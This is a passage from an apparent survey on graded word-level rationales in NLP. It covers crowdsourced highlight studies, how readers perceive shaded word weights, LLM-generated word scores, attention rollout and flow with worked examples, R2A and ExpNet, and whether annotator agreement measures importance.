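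In the main experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments. Some workers saw no highlights. For the others, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights (good or suboptimal), and the rest had bad or neutral ones. Each worker saw only one of these mixtures, so workers could learn how far to trust the highlights.

Workers were not significantly more accurate with useful highlights than with none. For the question about older adults, median accuracy was 0.78 when every text had a useful highlight and 0.67 without highlights, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.51). For the other two questions, the medians were the same with and without highlights, at 0.67 for technology and 0.94 for Amazon. But poor highlights could reduce accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts were significantly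 less accurate than everyone else.

The benefit was speed. With useful highlights on every Amazon review, the median decision took 9.45 seconds, compared with 15.62 without highlights. Highlights also made decisions about technology significantly faster, but not decisions about older adults. Those were already quick, perhaps because workers could scan for phrases such as "aged 60 and older".

However, speed alone is poor evidence that a highlight is useful. On the technology question, workers who saw only bad or neutral highlights were the fastest, with a median of 18.51 seconds, against 32.52 for workers without highlights. But they were significantly less accurate than workers who saw only useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think they learned to ignore the highlighted text and look elsewhere. That explains why the highlights didn't slow them down, but it is less clear why they were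 faster than workers who had no highlights.

A follow-up experiment used only long abstracts and the technology question, with useful highlights on 83% of the texts. When workers saw six abstracts per page instead of three, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds. When pages kept three abstracts but the task ran to 12 pages, the cut was 34%. Median accuracy was 0.67 throughout. With six abstracts per page, 41% of the workers offered highlights took on the task, compared with 23% of those without. The researchers note that the workers who stayed despite having no highlights may have been more committed, which could have hidden a gain in accuracy from highlights. If those workers also read more carefully, the difference in commitment could have exaggerated the time saved.

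### F1 by rating

Ramírez and colleagues also computed F1 separately for each grade of highlight. This F1 measures how well workers labelled whole texts, unlike token F1, which compares marked words. The table gives the results for the technology question. Without highlights, F1 was 0.717.

| Texts with useful highlights | Bad | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
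| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| All | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

The raters identified the extremes well. F1 was highest with good highlights and lowest with bad ones in every row where they appear. But in both mixed conditions, workers' F1 was about 0.1 lower with suboptimal highlights than with neutral ones, although the scale ranks suboptimal higher. Readers may stop looking after a partly relevant passage but return to the text after an irrelevant one. The texts with suboptimal highlights may also have been harder.

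If the four grades became weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, each step up would add the same amount. In the row for 66%, however, the first step raises F1 by 0.130, the next lowers it by 0.125 and the last raises it by 0.169, so no set of increasing weights would fit that pattern.

Results for the same grade also varied widely with the other highlights readers saw. F1 with suboptimal highlights was 0.556 when a third of the texts had unhelpful highlights, and 0.710 when none did. A highlight's usefulness therefore seems to depend partly on whether readers have reason to trust the other highlights, and a rater who sees only one passage cannot know this.

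Another condition of the main experiment used agreement shares instead of ratings. The researchers shaded each word to match its share, so a share of 0.6 gave 60% opacity. Words with shares below 0.33 had no shading, and words with shares at least one standard deviation from the mean also appeared in bold. In the example sentence, "great" would have full colour and "acting" a paler shade, while "but" and "is" would look like ordinary text.

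| Question | No highlights | Shading by agreement share | Good highlights, all texts useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 0.830 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Technology | 0.717 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Book review | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.960 |

Shading did slightly better than no highlights on all three questions, and it needed no quality ratings. Ramírez and colleagues attribute this to useful highlights outnumbering the others, so that the poor ones have little effect when all are combined. Good highlights did even better on two questions, but that comparison covers only the texts whose highlights were rated good.

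All these gains are small. When the researchers repeated the task without highlights in a later experiment, F1 for the question about older adults was 0.858 instead of 0.830, a larger difference than the gain of 0.015 from either kind of highlighting.

The later experiment used highlights from three language-processing programs, with 1,035 workers and 8,129 judgments. Two programs produced summaries without knowing the question, and the third looked for a passage that answered it. The researchers rated between 18% and 62% of the highlights as useful, depending on the program and the question. The question-answering program tended to find "evidence" even when a paper had nothing to do with the question, so its highlights could be misleading.

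A high rating from two trained people did not guarantee that a highlight would help. When the researchers kept only the machine highlights they had rated highly, F1 was lower than without highlights for technology (0.712 against 0.733) and Amazon (0.924 against 0.938), but slightly higher for older adults (0.863 against 0.858).

Ramírez and colleagues later released the individual highlights with their grades, along with the workers' judgments, so other researchers can test different ways of turning the grades into numbers. *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports a total of 27,711 judgments from 1,851 workers.

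### Ratings and help in free-text explanations

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, made a similar comparison with explanations written as sentences. Two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, wrote explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. One was trained only to write explanations, and the other was also trained to answer the questions. Three of the researchers judged 200 examples, answering yes or no to questions such as whether the explanation gave a valid reasoning path for the label. The reader was a classifier, which received explanations along with the questions, so the results are only suggestive for spans that people read.

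| Source of explanations | Rated valid | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 0.338 |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 28.5% | 0.460 |
| GPT-2, explanations and answers | 10.7% | 0.468 |
| People | 49.0% | 0.945 |

Raters found one program's explanations valid almost three times as often as the other's, but the classifier did equally well with both. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the lower-rated explanations contained more new information, which was mostly false but may still have given the classifier useful hints. In one example, the question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artefacts, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The higher-rated program sensibly explained that painful memories are not a feeling. The lower-rated program produced an odd sentence about a person who fears embarrassment, but that sentence did mention two feelings.

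Human explanations had the highest ratings and helped far more than the others. But some of them reveal the answer by saying that an option is wrong, so their advantage may have little to do with good reasoning. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, raters judged around two-thirds of the generated explanations valid, but the classifier did worse with them (0.866 and 0.863) than with no explanation (0.898).

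Kunz and colleagues conclude that researchers should design explanations for a specific use, because the ones that convince people may not be the ones that improve a classifier. Northeastern University's *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* proposes judging an explanation by how much it helps or harms a model's performance, rather than by people's opinions of it. This suits people who collect explanations as training data, but it would be a poor guide for choosing highlights for human readers, who might gain nothing from a false explanation that helps a model.

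Automatic scores have also been poor predictors of a rationale's usefulness. Kamp and colleagues found that a good sufficiency score did not predict whether training with a rationale would improve classification.

### How readers perceive displayed weights

Shading words by weight helps only if readers see the weights as intended. Schuff and colleagues tested this by showing 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences each, with the words coloured in different strengths of red. They told the workers that the colours showed how important each word was to a program that judged sentiment, then asked them to rate one word's importance from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the colour strengths at random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves had to come from the readers.

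Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other things mattered too:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area. Beyond eight letters, the ratings fell again.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
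- A word's rank within its sentence mattered, so the same shade looked less important next to darker ones.

The participants' comments partly explain this. One gave a word a 3 because its shade was the third darkest of four. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because it was hard to see why a full stop would matter. That participant was partly judging what would matter to a person, which was a different question. Usefulness raters could easily make a similar mistake and rate how convincing they find a passage themselves instead of how much it would help someone else.

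A study in which 25 German speakers did a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of colour, word length, sentence length and time. A third study, with 60 participants, used weights computed from a real sentiment model and again found effects of word length and rank.

Because of these effects, equal weights can look unequal. If "is" and "acting" both had a weight of 0.6, readers would probably take "acting" to be more important because it is longer. Replacing the colours with bars above the words removed the effect of word length, since every word had the same space for its bar. The effect of rank remained, although the bars had a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors, which removed the rise over time but produced a new distortion related to word length.

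### Word scores from language models

People need hours to rate every sentence in a few articles, and rating every word would take longer, so researchers have begun asking language models for the scores. *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of spellings such as "sooo good", used GPT-4 to split each sentence into words and score each word from 1 to 5 for its importance to the sentiment. The study then used these scores as sample answers in instructions for other models.

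The wording of the prompt determines what the numbers mean. *BACH-V* (2026) uses a prompt to score each word in a paragraph from 0 to 6 by how much it brings a particular human value to mind, with a verbal label for each grade. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) includes a prompt for one whole-number score per distinct word, based on all its occurrences together. If a review contained "great" once in praise and once in "a great disappointment", both uses would share one weight.

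The word scores a model generates are also subjective ratings, and the model may have reached its answer without relying on those words. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* includes a variant that computes word scores from the model's attention or gradients instead of prompting the model for them.

Most comparisons with people's scores involve isolated words. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), researchers ask language models questions from earlier human studies, such as how arousing a word is on a scale from 1 to 9. They record the model's answer and also average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the average is 4.1. This gives finely graded scores from a single model, but it treats the steps of the scale as equal.

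In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), automatic ratings of how concrete words are had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings. Usefulness is harder to rate, because the usefulness of a word like "great" depends on the sentence and on the decision the reader has to make, while "table" is concrete in almost any sentence. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent bias, since rating every word one step too high wouldn't change the correlation.

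*Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) examines words in the context of instructions to language models. It compares how often people chose each word as important with how often the word proved significantly important to a model across several tasks. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5-turbo matched people closely, while open models, especially Llama 2, matched them less well. The human figures are closer to agreement shares than to ratings of usefulness.

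Other recent comparisons use yes-or-no marks. *Learning to Explain* (2026) had language models highlight the tokens that justified a label and checked the results against the human marks in *HateXplain*. It then marked about 6,000 film review sentences the same way, keeping only those the model also labelled correctly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own prediction, and found that larger models' edits overlapped more with human rationales. These results concern which words models pick, and a model could pick the same words as people but grade them quite differently.

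The closest evidence on grades themselves comes from written explanations. *Acorn* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected quality ratings for 3,500 explanations and had language models rate them too. Adding the larger models' ratings maintained or increased the agreement among raters, so these models differed from people no more than people differed from each other. They could plausibly replace a human rater, but they would repeat people's mistakes about what helps. For example, a model that perfectly copied the two researchers in the highlighting study would still rank suboptimal highlights above neutral ones.

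## Weights from attention

The main reason to use attention weights as a rationale is that they are part of the calculation that produces the model's answer. For example, if a classifier predicts the label from a weighted average of its word representations, changing the weights would change that average. A language model that scores words from 1 to 5, by contrast, writes the scores as text, separately from the calculation that produced its answer. Researchers still dispute how much attention weights explain.

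A trained model also computes attention weights for every token of any text without annotators or raters. These weights can distinguish between words within a highlighted span. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, give the example of a hotel review in which the annotator marked "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". The annotator gave "but" and "so" the same mark as "clean", while attention weights can favour "cleanest", "rooms", "clean" and "bathroom".

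### From scores to weights

The classifier in that study has a single layer of attention, so it computes exactly one weight per token. An encoder first turns each token i into a vector h(i), a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The classifier then computes a score, a weight and a weighted sum:

s(i) = q · tanh(W h(i) + b)

α(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summing over all tokens j in the text

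c = Σ α(i) h(i)

The remaining layers predict the label from c. Training adjusts W, b and q, along with the other parameters, to reduce errors in the predicted labels, without using any annotation of which words deserve weight.

The table shows a worked example for the three words "acting is great", using made-up scores. Each representation is a single number here, though real ones have hundreds.

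| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Representation | Weight × representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| great | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 0.65 |

The word "is" gets 9% of the weight but adds nothing to the sum, because its representation is 0. A word's effect on the average therefore depends on its representation as well as its weight.

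Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, every token has its own query vector instead of sharing one q. Each token also has a key, which other tokens' queries are compared with, and a value, which goes into the weighted sum. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

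Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each key. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token, so Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d. In their main model d is 64, so they divide by 8. A difference of 8 between two dot products then gives one token 2.7 times the weight of the other, instead of almost 3,000 times.

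### Getting one weight per word from a transformer

A transformer repeats this calculation in several layers, and each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel. Each head produces a square table in which each row contains the weights for updating one token's representation. The weights in a row sum to 1.

BERT-base, a transformer that researchers often use for classification, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It adds a classification token to the start of the text and predicts the label from that token's final representation. With this token, "The plot drags but the acting is great" produces 144 tables of 81 weights each, or 11,664 weights, even if we ignore BERT's other special tokens. A numerical rationale for the sentence needs only eight weights, one per word.

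The next table shows a made-up two-layer model that reads only "acting" and "great". Each weight is an average over the heads in its layer.

| Layer | Token being updated | Weight on classification token | Weight on "acting" | Weight on "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classification token | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | acting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | great | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Classification token | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
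| 2 | acting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | great | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A common choice is the last layer's row for the classification token, since the prediction comes from that token. This row gives "acting" 0.45 and "great" 0.30. If we drop the classification token's weight on itself and rescale, the two words get 0.60 and 0.40.

Another option is to average each column of the last layer over all queries, which measures how much weight a word receives across all tokens. "Great" now scores highest, because the rows for "acting" and "great" both give it a high weight.

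Researchers can also select particular heads. *Learning to Explain* keeps all 12 heads of BERT's last layer separate. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) compares training 3 of the last layer's heads with training all 12. Suppose layer 2 of the made-up model has two heads. In the classification token's row, head A gives the two words 0.60 and 0.15, and head B gives them 0.30 and 0.45. Their averages are the 0.45 and 0.30 in the table, but the heads rank the words in opposite orders.

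All these choices use only the last layer. By then, the representation at "acting" also contains information from other words. In layer 1, the row for "acting" puts 0.80 of its weight on "great", so when the classification token later attends to the position of "acting", it also receives information from "great". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace weights back to the original words.

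Rollout first adjusts each layer's table A for the fact that a transformer adds the result of attention to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. It treats the two parts as equal:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted tables of all the layers. In the made-up model, "great" can reach the classification token in three ways:

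- It moves to the classification token in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2: 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156.
- It moves to the position of "acting" in layer 1 and from there to the classification token in layer 2: 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.090.
- It stays in place in layer 1 and moves to the classification token in layer 2: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135.

The total is 0.381. The same calculation gives "acting" 0.163, so rollout ranks "great" well above it.

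Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each adjusted weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could flow between a word and the classification token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the three paths from "great" carry 0.25, 0.225 and 0.15.

| Rule | acting | great |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token's row, average of heads | 0.60 | 0.40 |
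| Classification token's row, head A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Classification token's row, head B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average over all queries | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Flow | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Every row of this table is for the same model run on the same text, with the two words' weights rescaled to sum to 1. The "attention weight of a word" in a transformer is therefore undefined until someone chooses a rule for computing it.

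### Comparing the rules

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention, rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, "key" is the useful word and "cabinets" is a distraction. The researchers replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's weights.

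| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow were much better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, did about as well as either. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly disappeared in a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema found that the last-layer weights' correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

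A different standard can reverse the ranking of raw attention and rollout. *Learning to Explain* compared the highest-weighted tokens from a BERT sentiment classifier with human marks on film review sentences. Token F1 was 0.327 for raw attention, 0.133 for rollout and 0.258 for tokens picked at random. On *HateXplain*, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.362 for raw attention and 0.356 for rollout.

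Rollout is also an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its rollout results as describing how attention passes information along, not exactly how the model's representations change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, notes that rollout gives the same weights whichever class the model prefers. Raw attention has the same limitation. In the example sentence, both "drags" and "great" could have high weights, and the weights would not show that only "great" supports the label "positive".

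In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens tend to receive more weight. Suppose each token in a three-token text spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The first token gets 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second and 1/3 from the third, an average of 0.61. The last token gets an average of 0.11. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout or flow to such models.

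In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use data to set how much each attention head counts. Their method, AT2, gives each head in each layer a coefficient. A token's score is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by the coefficient for its head. They repeatedly removed a random half of the tokens from a model's input, measured how the probability of its original response changed, and chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This took 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples, but scoring a new text requires none.

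In one example, a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One attention head gave high weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. A plain average counts all the heads equally. Averaging scored poorly for one of the models tested, Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 did about as well as methods that have to remove parts of every new text many times.

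AT2 scores estimate how much removing a token would change the model's response. They are no longer attention weights in the ordinary sense, because the coefficients can be any real numbers and so the scores need not sum to 1.

### Learning to turn human marks into attention

Bao and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on only 200 labelled reviews, too few for it to learn good attention weights by itself. Annotators' marks could serve as reference attention, but they are binary, vary between annotators and don't account for how a particular model works.

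To find out how much this matters, the researchers trained classifiers on large sets of labelled hotel reviews and called the resulting attention weights "oracle attention". They trained new classifiers on 200 reviews, using either oracle attention or human marks as the target for their attention weights. Average accuracy over three tasks was 89.98% with oracle attention and 85.22% with human marks.

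Oracle attention isn't available for a new task with few labels. Bao and colleagues therefore learned how marks correspond to good attention on tasks with plenty of data (source tasks), then applied this to the new task (the target). They thought this would work because attention treats marked words similarly across topics, giving relevant nouns and adjectives more weight than words like "the" and "but".

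Their model, R2A (rationale to attention), has three components:

1. **Source classifiers.** A shared encoder reads the source reviews, and each task has its own attention layer of the kind described above. The loss L(label) is the error in predicting the labels. With enough data, these classifiers learn good attention weights, which the third component then tries to reproduce.
2. **A representation that works across topics.** The encoder also learns to predict each word from the words before it and from the words after it, with loss L(lm). A further layer transforms the representations to make source and target reviews hard to tell apart. Its loss, L(wd), is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.
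3. **An attention generator.** For each word, this network receives the transformed representation, a 0 or 1 for whether the word is marked, and how often that word appears in the task's rationales. It predicts an attention weight for every word. The loss L(att) compares its predictions α̂ with the source classifier's weights α.

The attention loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional:

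L(att) = max(0, 1 − cos(α, α̂) − 0.1)

The loss is zero once the similarity reaches 0.9, so the generator does not have to get every grade right. If the source classifier gives two words 0.5 each and the generator predicts 0.35 and 0.65, the similarity is 0.96 and there is no penalty. All three components train together on a weighted sum of the losses:

L = L(label) + λ₁ L(att) + λ₂ L(lm) + λ₃ L(wd)

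The source tasks had about 113,000 training examples, far too many for people to mark. Bao and colleagues instead used machine-made rationales from an earlier method, in which one network selects a short set of words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The generator therefore learns from machine-made rationales but later works with human ones.

For the target task, the generator turns the human marks on the 200 reviews into attention weights. A new classifier then learns from both the labels and these weights. Once trained, it can classify reviews that nobody has marked.

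#### Beer and hotel reviews

The source tasks were to judge whether reviews were positive or negative about a beer's look, aroma and palate. The target tasks were to judge hotel reviews on location, cleanliness and service. Five students marked rationales in 200 reviews for each task, choosing short, coherent passages that were enough to support the label. They marked about 13 to 18 of the roughly 150 tokens in each hotel review. R2A also used 14,472 unlabelled hotel reviews, but no labelled ones before it generated the weights.

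The comparison included a basic classifier, the rationale method of Zaidan and colleagues, and two versions of R2A's final classifier without the generated attention. It also included the network from *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016), which estimates the probability that each sentence contains a rationale and uses it as the sentence's weight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

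| Method | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier (word sequences) | 78.65 | 86.44 | 85.34 |
| Zaidan and colleagues' method | 79.09 | 86.68 | 86.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues' network | 79.28 | 89.01 | 87.91 |
| Transfer from beer, no marks | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Transfer from beer, marks as reference attention | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Transfer from beer, R2A attention | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
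| Transfer from beer, oracle attention | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

R2A beat every method except the one with oracle attention. For location, it cut the error rate from the best alternative's 17.90% to 15.48%, a relative reduction of 13.5%. The reductions for cleanliness and service were 15.0% and 16.7%, for an average of 15.08% across the three. This is a gain of about two percentage points in accuracy.

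Bao and colleagues also tried transferring from two aspects of beer to the third. R2A again did best, but it reduced error by only about 7% on average. For palate, accuracy rose from 74.66% to 75.24%, and even oracle attention reached only 75.50%.

Marking rationales saved a lot of labelling on the hotel tasks. A classifier trained without rationales needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three tasks to match the accuracy R2A reached with 200 marked ones. Even if marking doubles the cost of labelling a review, R2A's 200 reviews would cost as much as 400 without marks. But this comparison leaves out the labelled beer reviews R2A also used, so it applies best to someone who already has a large labelled dataset on a related topic.

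#### What an R2A weight measures

R2A uses the annotator's marks to estimate the attention that a well-trained classifier would give each word, and this estimate is the word's weight. The same marks could produce different weights with another encoder or other source tasks.

The estimates were fairly good by this standard. The average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to the oracle attention was between 0.24 and 0.31 for R2A's weights, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for the human marks. But the oracle is a classifier with the same kind of attention layer, so closeness to it is not independent evidence that the weights reflect importance.

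The gain in accuracy may come from grading the marked words, from giving weight to words that the annotator left out, or both, since the generator can do either. The experiments do not separate the two effects, so it would be useful to compare R2A with a version that grades only the marked words.

### Simpler ways to grade a marked span

R2A needs a large related dataset. Several other methods assign weights to marked words without one.

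The simplest is to give every marked word an equal share. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) and *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) both use this as reference attention. If an annotator marks d tokens, each gets 1/d and the others get 0, unlike in the softmax recipe of *HateXplain*, where unmarked tokens keep some weight. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* penalises a model for departing from these shares A\* with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

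KL(A\*‖A) = Σ (1/d) ln((1/d) / A(i)), summing over the marked tokens

For the marks {acting, great}, the target weight for each word is 0.5. A model that gives them 0.60 and 0.12 has a divergence of 0.62, almost entirely because "great" gets too little weight. Equal shares depend only on which words the annotator marked and how many. "Great" gets 0.5 if the annotator marks two words and 0.05 if the annotator marks twenty, even if it matters just as much to the review.

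In *Beyond Topical Similarity*, Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026) weight words by part of speech. Their system searches reports of clinical trials for passages that answer a question, such as whether a school programme improved pupils' knowledge of tobacco. Experts had marked the passages containing the evidence. Within those passages, nouns and verbs get a weight of 1.0, adjectives 0.9, adverbs 0.8, numbers 0.7, auxiliary verbs 0.4, prepositions 0.3, articles 0.2 and punctuation 0. Words outside them get 0.

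This removes much of the weight from filler words without further annotation, and anyone can check the rule. But the rule doesn't take into account the question the reader is trying to answer. In "acting is great", the words start with weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, which become 0.43, 0.17 and 0.39 when divided by their total. "Acting" therefore gets more weight than "great", although "great" shows whether the review is positive. In a passage about a clinical trial, a number such as a p-value can be the most important evidence, yet it gets less weight than any noun.

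Vargas and colleagues train the classification token's last-layer attention row, averaged over heads, to match these weights. As they describe the method, they apply another softmax to the row before comparing it with the target. Because the row already sums to 1, the second softmax makes the weights nearly even. In a passage of 128 tokens, no token could end up with more than about 2% of the weight, even if it had received all the attention. The model therefore cannot match a target that concentrates on a few words. The ablations in the main text vary the strength of this training and other settings but do not compare part-of-speech weights with equal weights, so it is unclear whether grading the weights helped.

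### Predicting marks from attention patterns

*Learning to Explain* reverses R2A's direction by using a model's attention to predict which words people would mark. Its method, ExpNet, describes each token with 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the layer's twelve heads supplies two, one from the classification token to the token and one in the opposite direction. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these weights into a score between 0 and 1. The network has only 417 trainable parameters, and BERT's own parameters stay fixed.

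ExpNet and AT2 both learn how to combine attention heads. AT2 learns from the effects of removing tokens, so its scores are meant to measure faithfulness, while ExpNet learns from human rationales and its scores are meant to measure plausibility. A high ExpNet score means that the attention around a token resembles the attention around words that people mark, whether or not the model needed that token.

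The researcher trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, using film review sentences, hate speech from *HateXplain* and sentences with grammatical errors. The table shows token F1 against human marks.

| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
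| Best existing method on each task | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on all three tasks and was the only method to beat random choice on grammar. But part of its advantage may come from the scoring. The existing methods had to pick a fixed number of tokens for every text in a dataset, such as three for each film review sentence, while ExpNet picked every token with a score above 0.5 and so could adjust the length of its rationale to the text.

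For a numerical rationale, the order of the scores matters more than the cut-off. The study measured this order with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. ExpNet had the highest AUROC on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. ExpNet learned from yes-or-no marks, so its training data didn't indicate whether "great" should score higher than "acting" when people had marked both.

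The most useful attention weights also differed between tasks. On film reviews, using only the weights from the classification token to each word gave an F1 of 0.397, almost the same as the full method, while the weights from each word to the classification token gave 0.269. On hate speech, the weights from each word to the classification token did best, with an F1 of 0.503 compared with 0.473 for the full method. The usual practice of taking only the classification token's row omits these weights.

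## Does agreement among annotators measure importance?

In the example sentence, three of the five annotators marked "acting", giving it an agreement share of 0.6. This could mean that "acting" is moderately important, less so than "great" but more so than "is". It could also mean that the annotators are divided, and 0.6 shows only how many took each side. Muscato and colleagues use both interpretations, describing averaged marks as preserving "graded token importance" but also treating differences between annotators as differences in perspective.

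Suppose each annotator privately grades a word's importance from 0 to 10 and marks the word if the grade is at least 6. The table shows made-up grades for four words.

| Word | Grades from five annotators | Agreement share | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

A and B have the same share, although the annotators are sharply divided about A and almost agree about B. C is nearly as important as B on average, but nobody marks it. D has the same average grade as A but a much higher share.

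The share of annotators who mark a word measures its importance better if they agree on the grades but differ in how important a word must be before they mark it. If five annotators' cut-offs are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, three mark a word that everyone grades 7, and all five mark a word graded 10. A more important word never has a lower share than a less important one. Zaidan and colleagues found that annotators differ in thoroughness, which makes varying cut-offs realistic, but agreement on the grades cannot be inferred from yes-or-no marks.

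### Words that do the same job

The share of annotators who mark a word can mislead even when they all agree about its importance. Suppose all the annotators of the review "Superb acting, wonderful script" think that "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough to show that it is positive. If the instruction is to mark everything relevant, both words get a share of 1.0. If it is to mark enough to convince someone, each annotator may stop after one word, and if half choose each word, both shares are 0.5.

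A word's share can fall because the review contains other good evidence. Three equally good words would get 1/3 each, while "wonderful" in "The script is wonderful" would probably get 1.0.

Annotators may also interpret the same instruction differently. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues describes a study of legal documents in which some annotators reasoned "holistically" and others marked only the bare minimum. If half the annotators mark both "superb" and "wonderful" and the other half mark one of the two at random, each word gets a weight of 0.75.

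The individual marks can help distinguish these cases. If "superb" and "wonderful" are substitutes and everyone stops after marking one, nobody marks both. If half the annotators rely on words of praise and the rest rely on something else, half mark both. Each word has a share of 0.5 either way, so the cases look the same in a dataset that contains only the shares.

Kutlu and colleagues designed their task to encourage judges to choose similar passages rather than find every relevant one. This helps with checking the judges' work, but an equally relevant passage could end up with no marks.

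### How instructions change the marks

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested seven instructions for marking important words on the same texts. The texts were 100 film review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset and 100 multiple-choice questions from CoS-E, a commonsense dataset. Crowd workers who had passed a screening saw the correct label or answer and decided whether each word was important. Three workers marked each text under each instruction.

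Four instructions were vague, asking for "words" or "parts" that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added four example annotations, which showed either a few key words or long, complete phrases. The last asked workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

The table shows the average fraction of words that workers marked and the fraction of those marks that fell on stop words (common words such as "the" and "is").

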